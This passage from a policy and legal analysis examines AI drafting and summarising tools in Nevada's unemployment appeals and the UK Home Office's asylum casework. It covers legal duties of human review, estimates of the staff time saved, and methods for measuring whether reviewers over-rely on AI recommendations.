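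5. There is therefore a significant risk that they will miss relevant evidence or decide on mistaken facts. Either can make a decision unlawful.

The barristers' conclusion is conditional, because they accept that no problem arises if the caseworker uses the summary as an aid and properly considers all the source material. From what they know of current practice, they don't think caseworkers are handing the decision to a machine.

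The Home Office's evaluation of the pilot stated that the asylum tools "do not, and cannot" replace any part of the decision-making process. A spokesperson repeated this to WIRED in October 2026 and added that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

This mostly misses the objection, because the barristers are worried about what caseworkers read. The department gave a better answer to a freedom of information request, which the opinion quotes. It said that the summary does not remove the requirement for the decision-maker to review the full transcript. If caseworkers' instructions contain that requirement, the barristers' complaint that they can see no clear guidance on the matter is much weaker, though the instructions would not prove that caseworkers read the transcript.

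The fourth premise is the weakest. A caseworker might read the whole transcript and still save time, because the summary helps her find things in it or means she doesn't have to write her own. The time saved is a reason to suspect that she skipped something, but it doesn't prove that she did.

The second premise has become stronger since the barristers wrote. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the Home Office later checked 203 of the interview summaries and 45 failed, or 22 percent, more than twice the pilot figure. The department has not published the form its checkers used, so a failure could be anything from a wrong date to a missing account of torture. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a follow-up from October 2026, reports that the department's experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries generated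 between April and July.

The barristers also rely on the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 case, which requires a public body to make reasonable enquiries before it makes a decision. They argue that the Home Office should have assessed the tools' accuracy, their effect on the quality of decisions, their potential for bias and the alternatives to them, and should keep monitoring all this in use. The department had tested quality by checking whether caseworkers with and without the tools reached each outcome in similar proportions. The barristers say it should have tested whether the tools picked out the facts that mattered. This may be the easier claim to win, because it doesn't depend on what any caseworker read or remembers, and the evidence would be in the department's files.

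The Home Office also confirmed that it had not followed the principles of the government's own AI Playbook, which include meaningful human control, according to Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy* page. It attributed this to the timing of the pilots. The admission has limited legal weight. The barristers think a direct legal duty to follow the whole Playbook is unlikely, though a court might use the Playbook to judge what a reasonable department would have done.

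### The one who decides must hear

In the United States, the federal law that entitles Ortega to a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal doesn't specify who must draft the decision or how long the referee must spend on it. The Supreme Court was more specific about welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), holding that the decision must rest solely on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and that the official should state her reasons and the evidence she relied on. A referee would break the first requirement by signing a draft that included a "fact" the tool had taken from someone else's old appeal.

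The rule that an official must personally consider the evidence comes from *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence or considering their arguments. The Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if this were true, because "the one who decides must hear".

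The Secretary did not have to attend the hearing to "hear" in this sense. The Court accepted that an examiner could take the evidence and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary himself considered and appraised it. An agency could fairly cite this in defence of AI summaries, but it would have to show that the tool is competent. Unlike a junior official, a tool also can't be held to account for what it leaves out.

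The case came back to the Court several times. By 1938 the Secretary had testified that he read parts of the record, read the agents' brief, discussed the matter with his staff and adopted their findings with a few changes. The Court declined to probe his mental processes. It struck down the order anyway, because officials who had argued the government's side had prepared the findings and the agents never got a fair chance to answer the government's claims. The parallel is imperfect because an AI draft doesn't come from an opponent, but Ortega would also face findings that the referee didn't write and that she never saw before the referee adopted them.

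In 1941 the Court went further in protecting officials, saying that lawyers should never have been allowed to question the Secretary about how he reached his decision and how much of the record he had studied. Under *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a challenger needs "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" to question an official about formal findings.

*Morgan* is therefore a demanding rule that courts seldom enforce. Ortega could not normally make the referee testify about whether she read the text message. Software logs might help, because they can show that nobody opened an exhibit, which is evidence of conduct rather than thoughts. But it is unclear how courts will treat such logs.

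Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets separate rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It treats a system as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects, even if a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. "Principal basis" resembles the CJEU's "draws strongly", but it determines which precautions an agency must take, not whether an official has decided a particular case. The memorandum does not bind states, so it does not cover Nevada's appeals tool.

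### Notice and consent

Nevada does not require claimants to consent before their appeal goes through the AI system. State senator Dina Neal told The Nevada Independent that the state was contracting away citizens' rights "without their consent, without their knowledge". Her bill to increase oversight of AI failed in 2025, and she plans to bring another in the 2027 session. The agency says that a human reviews everything, that the data stays in the continental United States, and that the state controls the encryption keys. These assurances are about accuracy and security and don't address whether Ortega should be told.

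The state's own AI policy prohibits agencies from using personal data with AI without anonymising it, and appeal files contain Social Security numbers and details about people's health, families and finances, as Edelman points out in *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024). Under that policy, the agency would have to remove a good deal of information before the tool could lawfully read a file. A claimant's lawyer could reasonably ask how it does so.

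Consent means little unless a claimant who refuses can get an ordinary decision without waiting much longer, so the agency would have to keep a second process running. Notice requires far less of the agency and can improve accuracy, particularly if it also shows the claimant the summary or draft. Ortega, for example, would immediately spot the words "the claimant conceded." But neither consent nor notice would show that the referee had decided the case herself.

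The Home Office has refused even to tell asylum seekers that it uses AI to summarise their interviews. It explained that the summary is an additional aid and that the caseworker still has to review the transcript. The barristers argue that asylum seekers have a common law right to know that AI is in use and to see the summary. According to Open Rights Group, claimants still weren't being told in October 2026. Illingworth observes that claimants may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary made from it. The department's reasoning holds only if caseworkers read the transcript. If some don't, the claimant is the person most likely to catch an error in the summary, but she can't do that without seeing it.

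EU law will be stricter once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, because agencies will have to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The GDPR already requires agencies to disclose automated decisions and give meaningful information about the logic involved, but only if Article 22 covers the decision. In the United States, the 2024 predecessor of M-25-21 required federal agencies to notify people whom an AI-assisted decision had harmed, but M-25-21 dropped that requirement in 2025.

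### Three reviewers

To show how the tests differ, the table applies each one to three invented reviewers, as if it covered them all regardless of country. The first is a referee who conducted the hearing and signs an AI draft after five minutes. The second is a caseworker who reads only an AI summary and then writes the decision himself. The third re-reads the whole record every time and has never disagreed with the tool.

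| Test | What it looks at | Referee, five minutes | Caseworker, summary only | Reviewer who always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Conduct over many cases | Depends on whether she had reached her own view | Probably not covered, as a summary proposes no outcome | Should pass, but may struggle to prove it |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Mostly authority | Passes if trained and able to reject the draft | Passes on the same terms | Passes |
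| UK meaningful involvement, with the regulator's guidance | Authority and conduct | Uncertain | Doubtful, as he ignored most of the data | Passes |
| UK duty to consider relevant evidence | Conduct | Passes if she weighed the exhibits too | Fails if the summary omitted something important | Passes |
| *Morgan* | Conduct, which courts rarely examine | Probably passes | Doubtful | Passes |

The referee spent only five minutes on the draft, but she may already have reached her own view at the hearing. The draft's reasons are a bigger problem than its result. If the draft says Ortega's account was inconsistent, but the referee disbelieved her for another reason, the signed decision gives a reason that nobody held, and Ortega would spend her appeal attacking the wrong point.

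The caseworker is the most worrying of the three, yet he does well on authority. He could open any document, was free to decide either way, and wrote every word of the decision. The tests built around recommendations hardly apply to him, because the tool never proposed an outcome. He breaches the UK duty to consider relevant evidence only if the summary left out something that mattered, and a claimant who has never seen the summary will find that very hard to show. An agency that buys a summarising tool because it seems legally safer than a drafting tool may therefore get less human review.

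A reviewer who reads each file and always agrees with the recommendation has done everything the law could require. But her agreement rate is the same as that of a colleague who accepts every recommendation without opening the file, and a court that followed the CJEU's reasoning about "almost all cases" might treat them alike. In an individual case, dated notes with page references, made before she saw the recommendation, would distinguish her from that colleague. For an office full of reviewers, the agency would need to know what they would have decided without the tool.

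## Measuring the time saved

Agencies justify these tools mainly by the staff time they save. The same figures provide some evidence of how officials review the output, because the time saved is time staff no longer spend on the case. However, published claims often include the time the program takes to write a draft but omit the time an official takes to check it.

### Machine time, verification time and total time

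Machine time is how long the program takes to produce its output. It takes up hardly any staff time, because the referee can do something else while the program runs. Verification time is the staff minutes spent checking the output against the record and the law. Total time is all the staff minutes from opening the case to signing the decision, including the hearing, verification and any corrections.

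Claimants care most about how many days they wait, which is a separate measure. If a claimant waits six weeks for a hearing, a tool that drafts the decision afterwards won't shorten that wait unless referees use the time they save to hold more hearings. Shorter waits don't prove that a tool saved time either, since waits also fall when fewer people appeal.

### A formula for the saving

The average saving per case is

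S = U − (V + eC)

where S is the staff minutes saved, U is the time the work takes without the tool, V is the verification time, e is the share of drafts that need correcting, and C is the time it takes to correct one.

Nevada's agency has put U at an average of 180 minutes, and its contract allows one wrong decision in ten, so e can be 0.1. The values of V and C are assumptions. Suppose that correcting a bad draft takes as long as writing the decision from scratch, so C is also 180 and corrections take an average of 18 minutes per case. If the referee checks each draft for 20 minutes, the tool saves 180 − (20 + 18) = 142 minutes. If she checks for 120 minutes, it saves 42 minutes, and if she checks for 162, it saves nothing.

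In this example, verification time affects the time saved much more than the error rate does. Doubling the share of bad drafts adds 18 minutes per case, while the longer check adds 100. An agency that publishes its tool's accuracy but not the verification time therefore omits the main factor in the time saved.

The value of C could be too high or too low. A referee can fix a wrong citation in a few minutes, but if the draft ignored an exhibit, she may have to start again. In Nevada, the agency also investigates why she disagreed with the tool, which takes other people's time.

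Careless checking can also increase the saving the formula gives, because an unnoticed error takes no time to correct. If the referee who checks for 20 minutes catches only half of the bad drafts, corrections take 9 minutes per case and the measured saving rises from 142 to 151 minutes. Claimants bear the consequences of the errors she misses. A measured saving therefore means little unless someone has independently estimated how many bad drafts were missed.

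The formula also leaves out the price of the tool. Nevada's tool costs $2.6 million in total, which would pay for 52,000 hours of a referee's time at $50 an hour (an invented figure). The agency would recover that money after about 22,000 decisions if the tool saved 142 minutes per case, or after about 74,000 if it saved 42 minutes.

### Nevada's claims

In June 2024, Carl Stanfield of the state's employment agency told The Nevada Independent that a decision took an average of three hours, while the AI could issue a ruling within five minutes. An employee would then check the ruling, but he did not say how long the check would take. By September, Gizmodo was reporting that the system would cut the time referees take to write a decision to five minutes in some cases. American City and County's *Nevada has a large backlog of unemployment benefits appeals* (2024) described a task of "up to three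 hours" that could take as little as five minutes. Both accounts presented the AI's processing time as the time a referee would need, and the second also changed Stanfield's average to a maximum.

In May 2025, Stanfield told Route Fifty that the AI takes two minutes to produce a decision and that the referee can spend another three to five minutes looking for errors. Without the tool, he said, a very simple decision takes 15 minutes to write and a complicated one up to a day.

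Three to five minutes is very little time for a complicated case. Stanfield mentioned hearings that last up to five hours. At an ordinary speaking speed of about 150 words a minute, a five-hour hearing would produce a transcript of about 45,000 words, which would take about three hours to read at 250 words a minute. In five minutes, a referee could read about 1,250 words, which might cover the draft but not much of the evidence.

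The 2025 figures are also hard to reconcile. A cut from three hours to between five and seven minutes would make the work roughly 26 to 36 times faster, but the state estimated a fourfold speedup. Perhaps that estimate covered the whole appeal, including the hearing.

A more serious problem is that the tool had apparently still not launched in March 2026. The minutes quoted in 2025 are therefore best read as estimates or test results, and the tool is very unlikely to have cleared the backlog.

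The March 2026 report also has the most cautious estimates. Without AI, the process takes from 10 minutes to several hours. With AI, the tool takes five minutes and human review can add 10 to 30 more. The agency had earlier estimated 3–5 minutes for review, and may have raised the figure because testing found wrong citations and missing documents. According to the report, two state workers will be involved in the process. If both check the draft, the agency should count the time each spends.

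The table applies the formula to these ranges. It assumes throughout that one draft in ten needs correcting and that a correction takes as long as writing the decision unaided.

| Case | Unaided time (minutes) | Verification time (minutes) | Saved (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple, 2025 estimates | 15 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Very simple, 2026 estimates | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Half an hour's work, long review | 30 | 30 | −3 |
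| Average case, long review | 180 | 30 | 132 |
| Full day's work, long review | 480 | 30 | 402 |
| Full day's work, half a day's review | 480 | 240 | 192 |

On the 2026 figures, the tool may save no time on simple cases. With a 10-minute review, it loses time on any case a referee could have finished unaided in under about 11 minutes, and with a 30-minute review the threshold is about 33 minutes. State senator Skip Daly, a critic of the project, doubted the promised efficiency for much the same reason.

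An average can hide this. Suppose that 60 of every 100 appeals take 20 minutes unaided and the other 40 take seven hours, which gives Nevada's average of three hours. If review takes 10 minutes for the short cases and 30 for the long ones, the long cases account for about 96 percent of the time saved. But a half-hour review is least likely to be enough for long cases with several witnesses and many exhibits. Even if reviewing a long case took three hours, the tool would still save four hours on that case. An agency could reasonably have referees write the simple decisions themselves and use the tool only for long cases, with hours set aside for checking.

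### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers small pilots of the department's two asylum tools, run between May and December 2024. It is much better evidence than Nevada's estimates because it compares caseworkers who had the tools with caseworkers who didn't.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
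| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Logged cases with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Logged cases without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32 percent) | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses | 26 (43 percent), then 6 (13 percent) | 39 (78 percent) |
| Interviews | 11 | 10 |

The summary pilot had two eight-week phases in the same two decision-making units, and the search pilot took place in two other units. The department chose the units based on availability rather than how well they represented the whole service. It doesn't report assigning caseworkers to the groups at random, so those with the tool may already have been faster or more experienced. Participants also reported their own times.

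The 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the interview transcript. Since this is a 32 percent saving, the comparison group must have taken about 72 minutes on average and the test group about 49. The 37 minutes saved on policy searches include roughly 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Both groups in the search pilot had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so this mix probably doesn't explain the difference. The evaluation gives no margin of error for either saving.

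Neither figure measures total time saved. A caseworker who saves 23 minutes on the transcript could lose some of them later, for instance by going back to look for a passage. A real saving should eventually lead to more decisions, but the evaluation doesn't report whether it did. In the search pilot, caseworkers with the tool logged 5.4 cases each and those without it logged 7.1. This doesn't mean that the tool slowed anyone down, because the groups may have differed in the hours they worked or in how completely they logged their cases.

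To check quality, the department sampled decisions from both groups and compared the proportions that its quality assurance system, Calibre, recorded as "sustained". For both tools, the proportions were similar in the two groups, and no decisions in the summary pilot were reported to have failed for reasons related to the tool. The evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions sampled. Even if checkers had examined every logged case in the summary pilot, and about three quarters had passed, a difference of up to 10 percentage points could easily have been due to chance. The evaluation's finding that the tools "did not appear" to affect quality is fair, but its conclusion that the summary tool "did not impact on decision quality" is too strong.

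Decisions of similar quality may still not be good. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, the borders inspector's report on the second half of 2025, Tuckett (2026) found that the main decision-making units had missed their quality target for over two years. The target is for at least 75 percent of decisions to receive one of the top two scores.

The survey percentages represent very few people. The department excluded the six responses from the second phase of the summary pilot, leaving 26 responses. About 20 of these caseworkers felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 17 would have kept using it, but only 11 thought it gave them the right amount of information. The 23 percent who were not fully confident in the summaries were about six people. For the search tool, 31 of 39 respondents were confident that its answers accurately represented the policy notes, and 21 would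 have kept using it. The 5 percent who lacked confidence in its accuracy were two people. Users reported that the tool gave enough information and references for 82 percent of their queries.

The evaluation acknowledges most of its limits. It says a larger sample is needed to judge value for money, and it recommends fixing the tools' known faults before a full rollout and evaluating the tools again afterwards. The Home Office gave all its asylum decision-makers the search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026, according to Open Rights Group. A minister was still quoting the savings of 23 and 37 minutes in March 2026, in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). In another answer on Parallel Parliament, he said that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had reviewed and agreed the methods. By late October the Home Office had "committed to publishing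 updated evaluations", Bot Mutiny reported.

### Why the pilots show little about reliance

In the summary pilot, technical specialists checked every summary and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete before caseworkers saw any. This was a sensible way to protect asylum seekers during a trial, but it means the pilot can't show how often caseworkers would have over-relied on the AI by accepting the faulty summaries.

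The specialists may have missed some errors. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) repeats a report by the news outlet Context that half the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them incorrect information. The published evaluation contains no such figure. If that figure is right, the 9 percent was an underestimate and caseworkers did notice some mistakes, but how many they missed is still unknown.

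The 23 minutes saved per case come from the caseworkers' logs and don't include the time specialists spent screening the summaries. If a specialist had spent 20 minutes on each summary (a hypothetical figure), the department would have saved only three minutes per case. In live use, though, specialists check a small fraction of the summaries, so caseworkers have to find the errors themselves.

Suppose a caseworker who notices a faulty summary loses the 23 minutes it would have saved and another five spent reading it. With the 22 percent failure rate from the department's later checks, the average saving falls to about 17 minutes. If nobody notices the faults, the logged saving will still be 23 minutes.

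That failure rate is uncertain. Illingworth reports that 139 of the 203 summaries passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. Of the 56 sent for a second review, 30 failed again. If only those 30 count, the rate is about 15 percent, still well above the pilot's 9 percent. The checkers also score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on this alone can't make it fail, so the true share of summaries that need correcting could be higher.

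The evaluation identified over-reliance as a risk but explored it only through interviews. None of the 11 people interviewed about the summaries felt that the output had influenced their decisions, and they said it couldn't have, because it doesn't replace any stage of the process. This is weak evidence, because people often can't tell what has influenced them. A caseworker can go through every stage and still read the transcript differently because she read the summary first. For the search tool, the evaluation reports only that "initial interviews" suggested caseworkers weren't relying on it.

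### Do large savings require a cursory review?

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that a person who reviews a draft "thoroughly and properly" does not save much time. In the formula, this would make V nearly as large as U. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that human verification often increases the workload.

Whether Shah is right depends on how officials spend their time without the tool. Suppose a referee spends 100 minutes reviewing the testimony and exhibits, 20 looking up the law and 60 writing, for a total of 180. If she still reviews all the evidence, the tool can save her at most 80 minutes, minus the time she spends checking and correcting the draft. A larger saving would mean that she was reading less. A cut from three hours to five minutes would leave time for a full review of the evidence only if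 that review had taken less than five minutes without the tool. An agency can work out the maximum saving before it buys a tool by timing a few dozen ordinary cases.

Measured time savings have been much smaller than the 97 percent cut implied by Nevada's 2024 figures. The summary pilot found a saving of 32 percent, and a trial of the Default Assistant, the Los Angeles court tool, found 25.9 percent. Nevada's tool could well save more than these two because, unlike them, it drafts whole decisions. But both results count against Open Rights Group's broader claim that checking cancels out the benefit.

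One reply to Shah is that the referee already knows the evidence. "They were there," Stanfield said of the referees, and so "they know what they're looking for." The argument is good when the hearing was short and recent and the dispute is about what the witnesses said. A referee who heard Ortega's testimony that morning doesn't need the transcript to see that "the claimant conceded" is wrong. The argument is weaker after a five-hour hearing, or after three weeks and dozens of other hearings. Memory doesn't help with an exhibit nobody discussed or a legal provision the referee has never seen. Remembering the hearing would also have helped the referee write the decision herself, so it reduces U as well as V. This may be why the simplest decisions take only 10 or 15 minutes without AI.

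The other reply is that checking a fact can be much quicker than finding it. If the draft gives the date Ortega quit and links to the page, the referee can confirm it in seconds, whereas finding it herself might have taken several minutes. This works for facts stated in the record, provided the tool cites the place. The summary pilot offers some support, because some caseworkers said its summaries saved little time because they had no references to the transcript. The reply doesn't work for a finding that something never happened, or for a judgement about which witness to believe.

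A single decision can contain both kinds of finding. Suppose the decision in Ortega's case would take a referee two hours to write unaided. With the tool's draft, the referee confirms six cited facts at a minute each, then spends 50 minutes on the recording and the exhibits to check the claim that Ortega never raised the problem with her employer. If one draft in ten needs an hour's correction, the tool saves an average of 58 minutes on cases like this one. The tool still saves time when the review is thorough, but much less than the agency's headline figures suggest.

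The objection is stronger for the Home Office's summaries, because the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript itself. Illingworth argues that a summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. But some transcripts run to 50 pages or more, and the group with summaries still spent 49 minutes, enough to read 50 pages at about a page a minute. The comparison group could have spent its extra 23 minutes rereading or taking notes.

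The time caseworkers spent writing summaries may have been useful. Open Rights Group argues in *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* that officers write summaries partly to put their own thoughts in order. A caseworker who receives a finished summary may read every page and still understand the claim less well than if she had written the summary herself. The pilot did not test for this. The risk is probably greatest when a caseworker decides a claim from someone else's interview, because she has no memory of the testimony and, if the summary lacks page references, no quick way to check it.

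## Measuring how far the recommendation changes decisions

An AI tool's influence is the number of decisions that would have come out differently if the reviewer had never seen its recommendation. An agency can look up the decision a reviewer signed, but it has to estimate the one she would have signed without the recommendation. Time saved is only indirect evidence of how officials use the tool.

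Counting how often reviewers agree with the tool is much easier than measuring its influence, because software can log agreement automatically. But reviewers can agree with the tool often even when it has no influence on their decisions. Accuracy can also improve even if reviewers have stopped judging cases themselves.

### A thousand cases

Suppose an agency decides 1,000 cases, each of which ends in "allow" or "deny". The tool recommends the correct outcome in 900, and reviewers who work without it would get 880 right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so reviewers are no more likely to go wrong in the cases that the tool gets wrong. All these figures are invented. The cases then divide as follows:

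- In 792 cases, both are right (90 percent of 880).
- In 108, only the tool is right.
- In 88, only the reviewer is right.
- In 12, both are wrong.

When there are only two possible outcomes, a tool and a reviewer that are both wrong have chosen the same outcome. They would therefore agree in 804 cases (792 where both are right and 12 where both are wrong) even if the agency never showed reviewers the tool's recommendations.

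In scenario A, the agency shows the recommendations and reviewers check them fairly well. They accept 890 of the 900 correct ones and 30 of the 100 wrong ones, so they agree with the tool in 920 cases. Each case has only two possible outcomes, so rejecting a wrong recommendation produces the correct decision, and reviewers decide 890 + 70 = 960 cases correctly. In scenario B, reviewers accept everything. They agree with the tool in all 1,000 cases and decide 900 correctly.

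| | Tool hidden | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the recommendation | 804 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Correct decisions | 880 | 960 | 900 |
| Decisions the tool changed | 0 | 116 | 196 |
| Reviewers' mistakes the tool corrected | 0 | 98 of 108 | 108 of 108 |
| Over-reliance | 0 | 18 of 88 | 88 of 88 |

The last three rows also depend on the assumption that seeing a recommendation never makes a reviewer reject an answer she would have given anyway. Under this assumption, 12 of the 30 wrong recommendations she accepts in scenario A match mistakes she would have made alone. The other 18 are over-reliance, because she would have decided those cases correctly without the tool.

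In scenario B, the number of correct decisions rises from 880 to 900 even though the reviewers exercise no judgement. An agency that tracked only accuracy would record a success, and it could defend the result because 108 people gain a correct decision and only 88 lose one. But the reviewers add nothing to what the tool would have done alone, and the agency could not honestly claim that an official decided each case. In scenario A, the reviewers add 60 correct decisions to the tool's 900.

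The assumption of independent errors matters a good deal. Hard cases are probably hard for both the tool and the reviewers, so they would share more mistakes than independence implies. With the same two accuracy figures, unaided agreement could be as low as 780, if they never err in the same case, or as high as 980, if the reviewers also err in every case the tool gets wrong. An agency that observed 920 agreements would need to measure unaided agreement first to tell whether the tool had moved reviewers toward its answers or away from them.

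A low override rate does not prove automation bias either. If a tool were right in 99 percent of cases and unaided reviewers in 98 percent, they would disagree in only about 3 percent, again assuming independent errors. The recorded override rate would therefore be about 3 percent even if reviewers never looked at the tool's output.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a scoring formula, not a language model, that recommends either cash bail or release without payment after an arrest. The trial showed the judge the recommendation in a random selection of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of the cases where it was shown and 69.9 percent of those where it was not. The effect of showing the recommendation is the difference between these rates, 5.6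 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

### Over-reliance and appropriate reliance as rates

Researchers usually turn the last two rows of the table into rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of a reviewer's would-be mistakes that a correct recommendation puts right:

relative AI reliance = mistakes corrected ÷ cases where only the tool is right

This is the report's appropriate reliance as a rate, and in scenario A it is 98 ÷ 108, or 91 percent. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects when she would have been right alone:

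relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ cases where only the reviewer is right

In scenario A, relative self-reliance is 70 ÷ 88, or about 80 percent, and the remaining 20 percent is the over-reliance rate. Reviewers in scenario B score 100 percent on relative AI reliance but zero on relative self-reliance, so an agency needs both figures.

Published studies use these terms inconsistently. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used the older definition, which counts every accepted wrong recommendation as over-reliance, regardless of what the person would have decided alone. By that definition, the over-reliance rate in scenario A is 30 percent instead of 20. Some studies also report a switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person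 changes to the system's answer. It is 59 percent in scenario A and 100 percent in scenario B, but it counts good and bad switches alike.

Both relative measures ignore the 804 cases in which the reviewer and the tool would have agreed anyway. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance from such cases. Only the other 196 of the 1,000 cases provide information about reliance, and only 88 of those are relevant to over-reliance.

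The measures also require the answer the person reached before she saw the recommendation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes access to that answer a basic assumption. Experimenters normally obtain it by having participants decide, see the recommendation and then decide again, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. An agency could do the same, but it would then be testing a different procedure from one in which referees read the draft first. A referee who has already written "allow" on a form may resist a draft denial that would have persuaded her if she had read it first, so such experiments may understate the influence of a tool like Nevada's.

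### Five ways to estimate influence

The available methods range from asking reviewers whether the recommendation changed their decisions to running a randomised trial. The better methods generally cost more, and the best have to be planned before the system is launched.

Interviews take a few days of staff time and can reveal how people use a tool, such as whether they read the summary before or after the transcript. They cannot establish whether the tool influences decisions, so the Home Office caseworkers' feeling that AI summaries hadn't affected their decisions doesn't show that the summaries had no effect. People's confidence in their own understanding is also a poor guide to influence. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers labelled excerpts from conversations, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions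 felt they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions testing their understanding, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's.

Records made during the work are more useful than recollections. In Choi, Akter and colleagues' *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts thought aloud while two assistants took notes. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and data from a randomised trial.

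Override logs take almost no effort to collect once the software records them. They show which requirements reviewers dispute, which reviewers never dispute anything, and whether overrides become rarer over time. They can't show influence on their own, but combined with a trustworthy error rate for the tool, they can show how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations. If the tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases and reviewers override it in 2 percent, they accept a wrong recommendation in at least 8 percent. The agency still wouldn't know whether unaided reviewers would have made the same mistakes.

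Blind re-decision means giving a sample of finished cases to a second reviewer, who decides them from the full record without seeing the recommendation or the signed decision. If signed decisions match the tool in 92 percent of cases and blind ones in 80 percent, the tool has probably influenced the original reviewers. Blind re-decision is the best method for an agency that has already given everyone the tool, but it is slow. At Nevada's estimated average of three hours a decision, a sample of 200 cases would take 600 hours.

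Reviewers also disagree for reasons unrelated to AI, so some cases should go to two blind reviewers to show how much disagreement is normal. The second reviewer didn't question the witnesses, and may take less care over a decision that binds nobody. Above all, the sample may be too small to measure over-reliance. Two hundred cases like those in the example would include only about 18 in which the tool was wrong and the reviewer would have been right without it. An over-reliance rate of 20 percent based on so few cases would have a margin of error of nearly 20 points. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 700 cases in total.

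A hidden run stores the tool's output for a case without showing it to the reviewer. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call such a tool "silently deployed". The run measures how often unaided reviewers agree with the tool, which is the one number missing from the logs. The agency pays for computing and storage, and forgoes any time the tool would have saved during those months. If the agency hides the output for three months and then displays it, it can compare agreement before and after. The comparison is fairly weak, since the law, the staff or the mix of cases may also have changed.

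An agency that tests its tool on old appeals can get much of this information without waiting, because referees decided those appeals unaided. The agency must remove each test case from any database of past decisions that the tool searches. Otherwise the tool may retrieve the referee's answer, which would make unaided agreement look much higher than it is.

Random assignment is the strongest method. The agency runs the tool on every case but shows the output only in a random selection of them. Any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is then due to seeing the output. The Wisconsin trial did this by showing the judge the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together?*, ran a trial on 4,681 child protection cases, where workers deciding which reports to investigate received an algorithm's support in real time. Their tool was not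 a language model either, but the trial shows that an agency can run a randomised trial in urgent and sensitive work.

A trial needs many cases. The Wisconsin estimate came from 1,891 cases and still had a margin of error of about 4 points. Staff must also decide the comparison cases without the tool, so the agency gives up some of the expected saving. Some officials may object to treating claimants differently at random, but a human decides every case, and nobody yet knows which group is better off. The agency can tell all claimants that it may use the tool, without revealing who is in which group.

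The comparison group has to work without the recommendation. In one experiment in Li, Zhu and colleagues' *From Text to Trust* (2025), even the control group saw the AI's prediction, because the researchers wanted to know whether adding explanations from a language model helped. Such a trial can compare two displays but can't measure the influence of the recommendation, even though a vendor could truthfully describe it as randomised and controlled.

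An agency can use randomisation to measure the recommendation's influence without knowing which decisions were right, but it needs to know this to judge whether the influence was good. This is especially hard in bail cases, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. In benefits cases, a panel can determine the right decision by reading the full record without seeing the recommendation, for about the cost of blind re-decision.

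Wang and Baiocchi's method uses those answers to summarise the tool's effect as the gain in accuracy divided by the gain in agreement. In scenario A this is 80 ÷ 116, or 0.69, which means a net gain of 69 correct decisions for every 100 that the tool changes. In scenario B it is 20 ÷ 196, or about 10 for every 100. The calculation assumes that no reviewer decides against the tool's answer because the tool gave it.

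### Why a short trial can mislead

A randomised trial measures only how reviewers behave during the trial, and they may behave differently after reviewing a thousand drafts. The share of cases in which they see a recommendation could also affect how they use the recommendations.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models three ways a tool's influence on reviewers can change. Reviewers may follow a tool more readily the more often they see it. They may follow it less if it flags more cases than they can handle. They may also lose trust as they notice mistakes, though this requires feedback, and a referee rarely learns that a decision was wrong.

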